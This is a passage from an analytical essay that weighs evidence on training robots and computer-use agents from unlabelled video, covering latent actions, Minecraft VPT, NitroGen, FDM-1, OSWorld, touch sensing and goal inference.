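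"Sufficiently varied" can be a demanding condition. Suppose one button always boils the water and the other never does, and one household presses the boil button 90 per cent of the time while another presses it 50 per cent of the time. Schur's method selects the least extreme effects that can explain the data, so it would infer that one button boils the water 90 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. With only two actions, exact recovery needs one household that always presses the first button and another that always presses the second. The requirement is looser with more actions, but people must still differ widely.

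YouTube channel names could serve as identities, but the identity must affect the next frame only through the action. Uploaders also differ in how powerful their kettles are and how they cut their films, which can also change the next frame, and a single frame may not show these differences. Schur's method also can't separate two actions that have the same effect, however varied the demonstrators are, so it merges them into one. This may be harmless for a robot that can use either action, unless the difference matters later. For example, pushing a lid until it looks closed and pushing it until it locks may produce the same picture until someone tips the kettle.

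### Camera shake and moving backgrounds

Online video violates the games' favourable conditions in more ordinary ways. A passer-by may change more of the picture than the cook's hand does, and a moving camera changes all of it. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) analyses the problem with a linear model and connects latent action learning to principal component analysis, a standard technique that keeps the directions in which data vary most. If a shaking camera causes four times as much variation as a moving hand, and the code can hold only one number, recording the shake gives the best reconstruction.

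In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) measured how much visual distractions harm latent action learning in four simulated tasks, including making a two-legged figure walk. They added moving background videos, changes in the agent's colour and camera shake, but kept these mild enough that a behavioural clone trained with every action label still performed like the expert. LAPO nevertheless did worse than a behavioural clone trained only on the few labelled trajectories that LAPO used in its final stage.

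The bottleneck was part of the problem. If background motion accounts for more of the change between frames than the agent does, a tight bottleneck tends to make the encoder keep the background and discard the action. Nikulin and colleagues removed the quantisation and widened the code from 128 numbers to 8,192, so that it could hold the action along with the noise. They also trained the model to predict a compact representation instead of pixels, much as LeCun recommends. Together with a few other changes, this cut the error of a simple linear predictor of the true actions from the codes by a factor of about eight. But the agent still did only slightly better than the clone trained on the same few labels.

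A larger gain came from using those labels earlier. When the researchers trained the codes to predict the true actions as well as the next observation, with labels for at most about 2.5 per cent of the data, average performance rose 4.2-fold, to 0.44 on a scale where 1 is the score of a policy cloned using all the labels. The earlier version had used the same labels only at the end, so the improvement came from using them to guide the encoder towards the changes that mattered while it was still learning. *LAFP* (2026) cites several studies in which labelling around 10 per cent of the data substantially improved the policies.

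Other signals can help separate actions from camera movement. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Focused Latent Action Enables Cross-Embodiment VLA Training from Human EgoVideos*, used a segmentation model to outline the person's hands. Their system uses one set of codes to reconstruct the hand region and another to reconstruct the background, which is meant to keep camera movement out of the action codes. For a simulated benchmark, they pretrained on videos of a robot and masked its arm. The full system succeeded in 91.8 per cent of trials, compared with 88.1 per cent for a rival latent-action system. But it scored only 85.4 per cent without an additional image encoder that gave the policy visual detail, so the comparison doesn't show that the masks were responsible for its lead.

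Masks also require someone to decide in advance what counts as the actor, which is not always clear in web video. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) notes that "action" has no well-defined meaning across such videos, and that the actors don't share one kind of body that a model could learn.

Camera motion is noise when the robot is an arm fixed to a table, but when a robot drives down a corridor, it is the clearest evidence of where the robot went. *OpenNWM* (Nie, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested navigation of this second kind, comparing codes trained to predict pixels, recorded motion, or both. On one set of robot routes, the trajectory error was about 0.98 with either kind of training alone and 0.95 with both. The small difference suggests that training on pixels alone can produce reasonable codes when the agent's own movement causes most of the change in the picture.

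### DreamDojo's comparison of latent and measured actions

These results leave open how much latent actions recover in realistic footage of people handling objects. *DreamDojo* (Gao, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a study led by NVIDIA, compared latent actions with measured hand movements. DreamDojo, a world model for robots, has a latent code of 32 numbers, and training penalises codes that carry a lot of information.

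The researchers compared four versions of the model. One had no pretraining on human video. The other three were pretrained on egocentric human video for 50,000 steps. One of these predicted future frames without any actions, one used latent actions, and one used hand movements recorded with gloves or an Apple Vision Pro headset. All four were then trained for 25,000 steps on data from the GR-1 humanoid robot, with its real commands. The tests used objects and actions missing from the robot data. The scores below are peak signal-to-noise ratios in decibels. Higher scores mean that the predicted frames match the real ones more closely.

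| Pretraining on human video | In-lab test | EgoDex test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.58 | 19.95 |
| Frames only | 20.80 | 19.92 |
| Latent actions | 20.91 | 20.34 |
| Measured hand actions | 20.96 | 20.47 |

On the in-lab test, latent actions closed about 88 per cent of the gap in score between no pretraining and pretraining with measured actions. On EgoDex, they closed about 75 per cent. Gao and colleagues call the benefit of predicting frames without actions marginal. That is fair for EgoDex, where the score fell slightly, but on the in-lab test this method closed about 58 per cent of the gap.

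The gap is small, at 0.38 decibels on one test and 0.52 on the other, or roughly 8 and 11 per cent less squared error per pixel. The comparison has no error bars. The gap may be small partly because even the version without human video started from Cosmos-Predict2.5, a large pretrained video generator. The experiment therefore measures what extra video of people's hands adds to a model that has already seen a great deal of other video. It also used the two smaller datasets, of 55 and 829 hours, rather than the 44,000 hours used to train the final model.

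The network that produced the latent actions also trained on robot video, including footage of the GR-1, along with the human video. This training required no robot commands, but the footage showed the robot's body, which could have made the network's codes easier to transfer. *GeoLAM* (2026) distinguishes training without action labels from training on human video alone, and learns its own codes only from human video.

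The DreamDojo comparison is still good evidence that latent actions can provide most of the benefit of motion-capture equipment for predicting pictures. But the scores do not measure how often a robot would complete a task.

### What the missing-action objection still establishes

Video can be useful for control even though it lacks recorded actions. People's actions leave visible evidence, from which models can learn something close to an action without being told what it was. In clean settings, very few labels can be enough.

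The objection counts against the strong reading of the claim, because an agent cannot use latent codes until labelled examples, trial and error or an engineer's rule connects them to commands. Making this connection is hardest across the embodiment gap, where a human movement may correspond to several robot commands or to none.

The middle reading still holds, but how much labelled data it requires is uncertain. In footage full of other movement, labels also have to show which changes the agent caused, and the experiments that measured this used small datasets. If 2.5 per cent of the footage still had to be labelled, the equivalent of Goldberg's 35,000 years of YouTube would require 875 years of recorded actions, several hundred times the largest robot dataset he reported. If the number of labelled examples matters rather than their share, as the roughly 125 trajectories in Nikulin's experiment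 might suggest, the amount of labelling required could be trivial. Researchers could test this by keeping the labelled set fixed while adding more web video, and checking whether the recovered actions improve or increasingly reflect other movement in the footage.

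## Computer screens and games, where actions can be read back

OpenAI has run something close to that test in the video game Minecraft, using one labelled dataset and increasing amounts of web video. Games and computer programs avoid most of the difficulties a robot faces. Objects on a screen have no weight, the agent acts through a keyboard and mouse or a gamepad, and most actions leave a visible trace. If agents trained on video still do badly in these settings, the lack of recorded actions in video cannot be the only problem.

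### Video PreTraining in Minecraft

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) paid contractors to play Minecraft while a program recorded their key presses and mouse movements. An inverse dynamics model trained on 1,962 hours of these recordings identified key presses in unseen recordings with 90.6 per cent accuracy, and its estimates explained 97 per cent of the variance in mouse movement. The researchers then found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video online and kept about 70,000 after removing footage with logos, players' faces or other game modes. They used the inverse dynamics model to label this footage with actions, then trained a network with half a billion parameters to imitate the play by behavioural cloning.

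The policy had the same controls as a person and chose 20 actions a second, which makes even simple jobs hard to learn by trial and error. Collecting one log takes 60 attack actions in a row, so a policy that attacked at random half the time would succeed about once in $2^{60}$ attempts. The cloned policy could collect logs without further training. It also swam, hunted animals and climbed by jumping and placing blocks beneath itself. Sometimes it turned logs into planks and planks into a crafting table, the workbench needed for most later tools. But it got no further, and it made 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors.

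The policy may have lacked skill, or it may have had the skill but no direction to use it. It couldn't take instructions, and many of the players it imitated would have had other goals. Its memory was also short, at 6.4 seconds of play according to *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024), a thesis that builds on VPT.

Further training suggests that the lack of a clear goal was a large part of the problem. When Baker and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on recordings of contractors who had ten minutes to build a house, it made 213 times as many crafting tables as before and began to make wooden and stone tools. A network without the video pretraining did far worse after the same fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the policy on web videos of players starting a new world increased crafting tables only 2.5-fold and produced no new skills. However, the house recordings had true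 action labels while the web videos had inferred ones, so a clearer goal may not explain the whole difference.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which an agent practises a task and becomes more likely to repeat rewarded behaviour. The agent's goal was to make a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes a proficient player more than 20 minutes, and it received a reward for each item needed along the way. An agent that started from scratch never learned to collect logs reliably. An agent that started from the video-trained policy, fine-tuned on the new-world videos, made an iron pickaxe in over 80 per cent of ten-minute episodes and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent. Human players made them in 57 and 12 per cent of episodes.

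This took about 1.3 million episodes, or more than 20 years of continuous play. Training on video made the agent competent enough to reach the first rewards, and it learned much of the rest through practice. The researchers also had to penalise the agent for departing from the video-trained policy, because otherwise it forgot skills before they became useful.

Baker and colleagues also varied the amount of web video from 5,000 to 70,000 hours, using an inverse model trained on contractor play to label the actions. Policies made crafting tables only when trained on more than 5,000 hours, and only the policy trained on all 70,000 hours could learn from the house-building recordings to make stone tools. This is good evidence for the middle reading, although the largest run also used a network about seven times the size of the others, which may account for some of the gain.

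In a separate experiment on a subset of the web videos, labels from an inverse model trained on 100 hours of contractor play were about as useful as labels from one trained on all 1,962 hours. The team estimates that 100 hours of play costs about $2,000. In Minecraft, then, a small set of labelled examples seems to be enough, without having to grow in proportion to the unlabelled video, but every video there follows the same game rules and every player has the same controls.

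### NitroGen and players who display their inputs

*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA-led study, extended the approach to more than 1,000 games by using videos that already showed the player's actions. Some players add a small drawing of a gamepad to the corner of their videos, whose buttons light up when pressed. The practice began mainly among speedrunners, who try to finish games as fast as possible, and later spread to other players.

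The researchers collected 71,000 hours of such video and trained a network to read the drawings. They made its training data by pasting gamepads with known button presses onto 8 million frames. On test recordings the network read the buttons correctly in 96 per cent of frames, and its joystick readings explained 84 per cent of the variance in joystick position. Training on all the footage made the agent do nothing too often, so they discarded passages in which the player was mostly idle, which left 40,000 hours. They also covered the drawing during training so that the agent could not copy from it.

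NitroGen therefore learned from video with action labels that people had published for their own reasons. In that respect, its data is more like web text than commissioned footage is. The model completed some tasks in many kinds of commercial games without any training specific to them, and it did about as well in randomly generated levels as in fixed ones it might have seen before.

Magne and colleagues tested transfer on two games. For each, they left the game out of pretraining, fine-tuned the model on it, and compared the result with an identical network trained on that game alone. Pretraining raised the task-completion rate by an average of 10 per cent in a dungeon game seen from above and 25 per cent in a three-dimensional role-playing game. With 30 hours of fine-tuning data from the role-playing game, the gain was 52 per cent for combat, 25 per cent for navigation and 5 per cent for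 tasks specific to that game. These gains are relative, so a 52 per cent gain would raise a completion rate of 40 per cent to about 61 per cent.

The model had learned what many action games have in common, but little that helped with the new game's own mechanics. A general agent would have to learn those from a few examples. NitroGen also cannot plan far ahead or follow instructions, and it chooses its actions from a single frame. Adding earlier frames did not improve it, probably because the current frame of an action game usually gives enough context. It is unclear how well the method would work in strategy games, which are rare in the data. *Building Foundation Agents with Internet Knowledge and Large Language Models* (Wang, 2026), a thesis by one of NitroGen's leaders, also proposes using more than video, by combining internet data with language models that plan and reason.

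### Agents trained on screen recordings

Ordinary computer work also leaves traces of a person's actions on the screen. If a "K" appears in a document, someone probably pressed the K key. But copying text changes nothing on the screen until the person pastes it, perhaps minutes later. An open labelling model for Mac recordings, hosted by FriendliAI, scored 0.86 on 44 checked clips on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and invented actions. It recovered the direction of mouse movements almost perfectly but their size less well, and it can confuse shortcuts that use the Command key with those that use Control.

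The largest project of this kind is FDM-1, which the start-up Standard Intelligence released in February 2026. The company's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes training an inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of recordings labeled with contractors' actions, then using it to label 11 million hours of video. The company trained FDM-1 on a portion of that video, although MPost's *Standard Intelligence Launches FDM-1, AI System Capable Of Learning Complex Computer Tasks* (2026) reports that it was trained on all 11 million hours. FDM-1 predicts the next key press or mouse movement from the preceding video and actions. It encodes frames compactly enough to take in more than an hour and a half of video at once, compared with six seconds for VPT.

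The company's demonstrations show FDM-1 shaping a gear in the design program Blender, finding a bug in a mock banking app and steering a real car. FDM-1 did not start from a language model, but its training included about 1.25 trillion tokens of transcribed speech.

In Standard Intelligence's internal tests, training on inferred labels gave better results than training on the contractors' recordings for hitting targets with the mouse and operating menus. Typing and verbal tasks improved more slowly, which the company attributes to errors in the labels. It says that with FDM-1, computer use is now limited by computing power rather than data. The evidence for that claim will remain thin until someone else tests FDM-1 on tasks that other agents have also attempted.

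Smaller projects have used a shared test, *OSWorld*, which has 369 tasks in real desktop and web programs and uses scripts to check whether the agent completed them. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) turned 39,000 YouTube screen recordings into 1.52 million labelled steps. Continued pretraining on these steps raised success on OSWorld-Verified, the version with officially checked results, from 9.3 to 15.8 per cent. *Watch and Learn* (2025) trained an inverse model on more than 600,000 web interactions and used it to convert tutorial videos into worked examples. Showing these examples to existing agents as they worked added up to 3 percentage points on OSWorld, which, like the VideoAgentTrek result, supports only the weak reading.

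According to GMagazine, the start-up Induction Labs pretrained its model Photon-1 on 18 years of computer video without action labels, and the model beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on the company's internal computer-use test. If others confirm the result, it would come closest yet to supporting the strong reading. They would also need to establish how much action data the company used after pretraining.

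### The lead of agents built on language models

Developers built the best computer-use agents differently. According to Standard Intelligence, they usually start with a model trained on text and images, fine-tune it on screenshots that contractors have annotated with actions, and then use reinforcement learning on particular tasks. When the OSWorld benchmark came out, the best model completed 12.24 per cent of its tasks and people completed about 72 per cent. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0 per cent and Claude Opus 5 at 83.4 per cent as of August 2026. Both worked from the screen alone, a category in which the leaderboard has no entry for FDM-1.

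The leading agents' advantage shows that a developer can build a capable computer-use agent without first training on millions of hours of video of people using computers. It does not prove that such video is poor training data, because the leading agents come from much richer companies and their training differs in many other ways. OSWorld also suits these agents. Epoch AI, a research group, describes its tasks as simple and notes that some come from forums and tutorials, the sort of text language models learn from.

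Longer tasks are harder for these agents. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a successor test, *OSWorld2.0*, on which one agent reached 54.8 per cent of the intermediate checkpoints. The agents could generally operate the programs, but they failed because they lost track of constraints, missed information that arrived midway, guessed when they should have asked the user, and did not check their work. Hours-long recordings of people at work might teach agents to avoid some of these mistakes, and FDM-1's long memory suits it to such recordings, but nobody has published a comparison.

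Language-model agents are also weaker at games. *GameWorld* (2026) tested 13 models on 170 tasks in 34 games, pausing each game while the model chose its next action. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that even with these pauses, the models scored below the two people used as a reference. Stronger models have appeared since, but fast reactions and fine control are hard to learn from text, and they are the skills NitroGen learned best from video.

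Across games and desktops, VPT gives the middle reading its clearest support, but only within a single game. The strong reading has no independently checked support, because VPT, NitroGen and FDM-1 all depended on recorded actions. FDM-1 used 40,000 hours of recorded actions, which is less than half a per cent of the company's video collection but more than eleven times the footage in the largest open robot dataset. Missing actions were only one obstacle. Even with mostly correct labels and human controls, VPT lacked a goal and a memory, and NitroGen could not plan.

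### Why a keyboard is easier than a kettle

Computer use avoids the embodiment gap because the person in the video and the agent use the same keyboard inputs. A key press also has much the same effect whenever the program is in the same state. The effect of a physical action is harder to predict from appearance, since two kettles that look alike may hold different amounts of water.

Practice is also easier in software. Standard Intelligence says its system can run more than a million trials an hour on 80,000 virtual computers, and can start thousands of them from the same point by copying a computer's exact state. VPT needed over 20 years of play to learn to make its pickaxe. The NitroGen team, like *GameWorld*'s, paused the game while the model computed its next action. A robot can't pause boiling water mid-pour while its model computes, or restore a broken cup from a saved state.

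FDM-1's driving demonstration is the best evidence that something learned on screens can help in the physical world. The company says that after fine-tuning on less than an hour of driving data, the model steered a car around a San Francisco block through a web page. It also predicted the driver's key presses better than a version that wasn't pretrained on internet video. But the model only had to choose between left, right and no key, which made the task close to a computer game. Making tea would require it to control a gripper in contact with a kettle, a lid and a cup.

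## Forces, touch and intentions that the camera does not record

### One picture, two grips

Lifting a cup takes more than putting the fingers in the right place. Suppose two fingers press on opposite sides of a cup of mass $m$, each with force $N$. Friction lets each finger support at most $\mu N$, where the coefficient $\mu$ describes how well the finger grips the surface. The cup stays up only if

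$$2\mu N \geq mg,$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For a cup of 0.3 kg and a coefficient of 0.5, each finger must press with at least 2.9 newtons. If the cup is wet and the coefficient falls to 0.25, the minimum is 5.9 newtons. Yet both grips can look the same on film, because a ceramic cup hardly changes shape under either force.

If a force leaves no trace in the frames, an inverse dynamics model can't infer it and a latent action can't encode it. Tracking the fingers perfectly would not solve this. In many robot hands, each finger receives a target position, and its motor pushes harder the further the finger is from that target. If the motor pushes with 1 newton per millimetre, gripping a cup with 2.9 newtons requires a target 2.9 millimetres beneath the cup's surface. Filmed fingers stop at the surface, so a robot that used their exact positions as targets would touch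 the cup without squeezing it and could not lift it.

### Brooks's argument from the human hand

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies made the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot, thinks this gap prevents robots from learning manual skill from video alone. He wrote *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (Brooks, 2025) in response to Figure and Tesla, which had announced plans to train their humanoid robots on video of people at work. He expects it will be more than ten years before anyone profitably uses humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity.

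Brooks describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles with the one she finally gets, and takes about four times as long. She can still see what she is doing and feel the rest of her hand.

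A camera does not record what a person feels through the skin, muscles and tendons. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some respond to gentle pressure, and others to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Sensors in the muscles and tendons register stretch and tension.

Brooks also criticizes the comparison with text. Speech recognition, image labelling and language models all learned from signals that people already knew how to record and reproduce for someone elsewhere. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs to understand speech. No such technology exists for touch, so there is no stock of recordings to learn from and little agreement on what a recording should contain.

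The films show that people rely on touch while they act, but the films are weaker evidence about what a learner needs in its training data. The woman had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips, and she did eventually light the match without feeling in them. A robot might learn from video what matches are for and roughly how to strike one, then learn the right pressure from its own sensors. In that case, Brooks would be right that visual data is not enough, but video could still supply most of the ability, as the middle reading holds. Brooks discloses that he has a stake in the dispute, since his current company builds wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why it bothers when humanoids are coming.

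### How much force people and models can see

Force does leave some visible evidence. Runeson and Frykholm (1981), in *Visual perception of lifted weight*, asked 26 people to judge the weight of a box by watching someone lift and carry it. The film showed the lifter and the box only as 21 bright patches, which hid the lifter's face and any straining muscles. When the box was 10 kg heavier, viewers judged it 8.7 kg heavier on average, with a standard deviation of 3.8 kg. In a second experiment, people who watched the lift live gave judgements that rose in step with the true weight, with a standard deviation of 3.1 kg. When they lifted the boxes themselves, the standard deviation was 2.0 kg, though they exaggerated the differences in weight.

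Viewers seem to judge the weight of a lifted object mainly by the speed of the lift. *Perception of kinematic characteristics in the motion of lifted weight* varied the speed, the angle of the hip and the length of a pause, and speed influenced viewers most. But speed depends on more than weight. The psychologist Geoffrey Bingham discusses how a lifter can make a box look heavier by raising it slowly. People also move slowly when they carry a light cup that is full to the brim.

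These experiments show that a video of movement can carry some information about force. However, an error of 3 kg is ten times the weight of the cup, and the errors may not shrink in proportion for small objects. The weight is also only one side of the grip inequality, so a viewer would still have to estimate the friction and how far the person's grip exceeded the minimum.

Computer models can use other cues, including changes in an object's shape. *EgoPHI* (2026) describes early methods that inferred forces from the motion of people and objects, and a later one that estimated force in keyhole surgery from visible deformation. Deformation helps most with soft objects. If the cup deformed by 1 millimetre per newton, its shape under the two grips would differ by 3 millimetres, which a close camera might catch, but a ceramic cup deforms far less.

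*TouchScale* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, based on 500 hours of recordings of people handling more than 1,500 objects. About 20 participants wore cameras on their heads and wrists, and gloves with 880 pressure sensors per hand. The researchers trained a model to predict touch from video, then tested it on recordings made with a different type of glove. They scored the overlap between predicted and measured contact from 0 to 1. Training on all the data instead of a tenth of it raised the score modestly, from 0.311 to 0.383. Even then, the predictions and measurements disagreed over most of the area that either marked as contact. Some of the error may come from differences between the gloves.

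The test also did not measure absolute force, which the cup example needs most. Li and colleagues rescaled the pressure in each recording so that its highest value was 1. A model could therefore score well by predicting where and when a hand presses hardest, without estimating whether the peak was 3 newtons or 30. *EgoPhys* (2026) tries to estimate absolute quantities, including the peak contact force and the mechanical work done in first-person video.

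If such predictions were good enough, engineers could use them to add touch labels to existing video. *EgoTac* (2026) aims to do this. But software can't recover a difference that the video doesn't show. Suppose half the cups in a video collection are dry and half are wet, they all look alike, and people always grip them with the minimum force needed to hold them. The prediction with the smallest squared error is then the average force, 4.4 newtons. A robot that used this force would grip the dry cups harder than necessary and drop the wet ones.

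### Learning force from a little contact

A robot that could feel the wet cup slipping would not need an exact label. It could start at 4.4 newtons and squeeze harder. This is the most promising reply to Brooks, because video would only have to provide a starting point.

The robotics company Skild AI makes a version of this reply in *Learning by watching human videos* (2026). It accepts that video doesn't show forces, torques or touch, but points out that people learn to make tea by watching someone do it and mapping what they see onto their own bodies, not from a list of torques to apply to a kettle. The company says its model can learn a new skill from videos and less than an hour of robot data.

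The tea argument is right about how adults learn, but adults have spent years handling things before they watch a tutorial. Skild AI says that people can learn this way because they already understand how bodies and objects move. Its model likewise gets that understanding from sources other than video. NVIDIA says Skild trains its models in simulations that represent force, contact and pressure, and The Robot Report lists teleoperation among the kinds of data behind the company's later model, S1. The "less than an hour" is therefore only what the model needed for the last skill, after it had learned about contact by other means.

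Niu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a clearer account in *T-Rex* of how much contact data a robot might need. They pretrained a model on 22,889 hours of first-person human video with hand-movement labels but no touch data. They then trained it on 100 hours of teleoperated robot data with synchronised touch readings, and finally on about 100 demonstrations of each task. One part of the network uses visual input to draft the next 16 actions. Another part uses touch readings to revise the draft every four actions, without waiting for the slower visual part to run again.

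Across 12 tasks, including moving an egg and screwing in a light bulb, the robot scored 65 per cent on average, with partial credit for unfinished attempts. A model based on NVIDIA's earlier EgoScale system, with similar human-video pretraining but no touch, scored 35 per cent. Two smaller policies with touch but no pretraining scored 3 and 6 per cent. Touch was therefore little use to a robot that had not already learned the general movements. Adding touch readings to another pretrained model, π0.5, only at the last stage lowered its score from 17 to 6 per cent.

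The comparison with EgoScale exaggerates the value of touch, because EgoScale seems to have lacked both the touch sensors and the 100 hours of robot data. Those 100 hours amount to less than half a per cent of the human video. Collecting them would take about 430 person-hours at the teleoperation rate cited earlier, 14 minutes of demonstration per person-hour. Dexterous hands may be slower to steer, but a company could still collect this much touch data for each new design of hand, and the shortage is far smaller than a gap of 100,000 years.

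Human touch data may further reduce the amount of robot data needed. Li and colleagues took a robot policy that already used touch and gave it extra training on their glove recordings, in which it predicted how touch would change. They then trained it on 50 demonstrations per task, and it succeeded in 57.5 per cent of 80 trials, compared with 22.5 per cent for the same policy without the extra training. Its success rate at sorting soft objects from hard ones, which is difficult to do with a camera alone, rose from 10 to 60 per cent.

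It is less clear that touch caused the improvement. The comparison policy lacked both the human video and the touch readings, so some of the benefit may have come from training on 500 hours of video of hands at work. The researchers' own measurements also raise doubts. Using all the glove data instead of a fifth of it nearly doubled robot success, from 30 to 57.5 per cent, but raised accuracy at predicting touch on robot recordings only from 2.87 to 3.31 per cent. Errors in predicting touch were only weakly correlated with errors in choosing actions.

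*Human-Centric Transferable Tactile Pre-Training for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports similar gains from 160 hours of data, though only 37 of those hours came from people wearing touch-sensing gloves. For another 106 hours, software marked contact wherever a digital model of the hand came close enough to an object, a method that does not measure force. The rest came from simulation. With this pretraining, a robot put a potato chip on a plate unbroken in eight of ten trials, compared with six without it. But it inserted a plug into a socket in only two of ten trials with a gripper and one of ten with a robot hand. The hand blocks the view in that task, so the robot has to rely mostly on touch.

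Touch data may also help a robot that has no sense of touch. *DexTaG* (2026) used glove recordings of people handling a marker pen and a hammer to guide reinforcement learning, then trained a controller that works without touch sensors. Brooks's objection is strongest against web video, which contains no touch data, and against robots that never practise, but much weaker against a robot that learns from video and then spends some time handling objects.

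### One movement, several goals

A robot can use touch sensors to correct its grip, but not to learn why it is holding a kettle. Brooks suspects that people do manual work by following a plan and using touch to adjust how they perform each step. Video doesn't record that plan either.

A person filling a kettle may want tea, water for pasta or a hot-water bottle. A viewer can often tell which by the end of the clip, but an agent has to choose before then. A policy cloned from such clips with no record of goals mixes the actions of people with different goals, much as a raw language model mixes the kinds of writer who might have produced a text. A robot using this policy might fill the kettle because most people do, then walk away because some people do that next. VPT, the Minecraft agent, seems to have had this kind of problem until it was trained on players who all had the same assignment.

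Long tasks depend on decisions that may never appear on screen. Suppose a cook starts the rice late because a guest has phoned to say their train is delayed. The video shows the order of the steps but not the reason for it, so a robot trained on it might start the rice late for every guest. The cook's hidden knowledge can also mislead a learner about what causes what. A written account of the evening might well mention the train, because readers want to know why things happened.

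### Inferring a goal from what someone does

Observers can often work out a goal by asking which one would make sense of the behaviour. Inverse planning turns this into a calculation. It starts from a model of how people pursue each goal and uses Bayes' rule to reason backwards:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal})\, P(\text{goal}).$$

Suppose that people who pick up a certain kettle want tea nine times in ten and want to clean it the other time. Those who want tea carry it to the sink half the time, because otherwise it is already full. Those who want to clean it always do. When someone heads for the sink, the probability of tea is

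$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 1 \times 0.1} \approx 0.82.$$

The person then pours out the old water. Among people at the sink, one in ten tea drinkers would do this and nine in ten cleaners would, so the probability of tea falls to a third. If the person then rinses the kettle, and both groups would do so equally often, the probability does not change. More footage helps only when people with different goals would behave differently. The footage would not show whether the person made the tea to be kind to a neighbour or to have an excuse to talk to them.

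An experiment with 14-month-old infants suggests that people start to reason in this way very early. *Rational imitation in preverbal infants* (Gergely, Bekkering and Király, 2002) describes how the infants watched an adult switch on a light-box by touching it with her forehead. Later, 69 per cent of the infants used their own heads if the adult's hands had been free, but only 21 per cent did if she had been holding a blanket around herself with both hands. By Bayes' rule, an adult who only wanted the light would be unlikely to use her head when her hands were free, so the head may matter. When her hands were full, she had an obvious reason to use it. Gergely argues that infants can make such inferences without any idea of what the adult is thinking. They need only relate the action, its result and the constraints of the situation, all of which can appear in a video.

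Other researchers have questioned whether the infants reasoned at all. *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* reports a replication in which 71 per cent of infants copied the head touch when the adult's hands were free and 29 per cent when they were occupied. But when infants had time to get used to the blanket beforehand, 73 per cent copied an adult whose hands were occupied. The blanket may have distracted the infants who were not used to it. On another account, infants copy movements that their own bodies can easily match. In *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, infants imitated most often when the adult's hands were on the table, whether free or each holding a ball. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) reply in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* that such results have other explanations.

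Inverse planning works as a method whichever side is right in this dispute about infants. A robot would need it to avoid copying actions that only made sense in the demonstrator's situation, such as opening a door with an elbow because both hands were full. Its weakness is that somebody has to supply the list of possible goals and the model of how people pursue them. A system could learn part of this from how clips usually end, and engineers mostly turn to language for the rest.

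### Narration and the debt to text

The simplest way to find out what people intend is to have them say it. For *EgoTL*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 50 volunteers to wear cameras while doing household tasks and to state each step before taking it. In one example, a person planned to walk straight to an object, found a chair in the way and decided to move it first. Someone describing the video afterwards would probably say only that the person moved the chair and went on. That description would leave out the original plan and the reason for changing it, and a robot would need both when something other than a chair is in the way.

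Liu and colleagues compare their dataset with 14 earlier first-person datasets, of which two have narration recorded during the task, six have descriptions added afterwards and six have neither. They report that training existing models on the spoken plans, together with measured distances and directions, improved the models' planning. However, their dataset is small, with 400 episodes of two to four minutes, or at most 27 hours. Much of the speech only names the next movement, such as turning left, and the researchers told the volunteers to place some of the obstacles.

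Web video contains a lot of speech, which can state intentions that the images don't show. A presenter who says "take it off the heat now or it will turn bitter" gives both a goal and a reason, more directly than silent clips could. But most people don't explain their actions while washing up, and presenters explain what they think viewers don't know. They rarely mention obvious reasons, such as why they keep a full cup away from a laptop.

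Engineers can also ask a model trained on images and text to describe silent footage, but the model may guess at people's intentions. Liu and colleagues give the example of a clip in which someone puts a box of biscuits in a fridge. The automatic caption described the person as looking for a suitable spot inside, which neither of the two human descriptions mentions. That intention is plausible, but the model could have learned it from text. An agent trained on such captions would learn purposes that a language model predicted rather than people's actual purposes, which nobody recorded.

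An agent built this way learns much of what it knows about purposes from text. In a vision-language-action model, the user's instruction provides the immediate goal, and the model relies heavily on its pretrained language component to interpret the instruction and divide it into steps. Video adds knowledge of how people carry out those steps. Video still has an important role, but this reliance on text weakens the strong reading of the analogy, because text supplied language models with both the reasons and the actions.

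An agent can be given a goal as a picture instead of in words, as in the navigation test by Tong and colleagues, which used a picture of the destination. A picture can specify a full cup on the table, but it doesn't show whether it must be that particular cup, whether spilling matters or when to give up. Video may teach some of these conditions, because people who regularly turn pan handles away from the edge of the stove reveal something they care about. But an agent could learn the habit without the reason for it, and then fail to take similar care with a hot iron on an ironing board.

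Experimenters could test whether a robot gets its goal from video footage or from the instruction and its language component by asking for something people seldom do on film, such as steeping tea in cold water. If the robot boils the water anyway, it got its goal from the footage. If it doesn't, it got its goal from the instruction and the language component, and the experimenters could then check whether it still handles the cup as people do.

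## Whether watching can teach the effects of one's own actions

A robot that learned from cooking videos could get the effects of its own actions wrong, even if every video came with a perfect record of each movement, each force and what the cook was trying to make. A cook's reason for taking a pan off the heat may also be the reason the dinner turns out badly. A robot that takes the pan off for some other reason, or for none, can get a different result.

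### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

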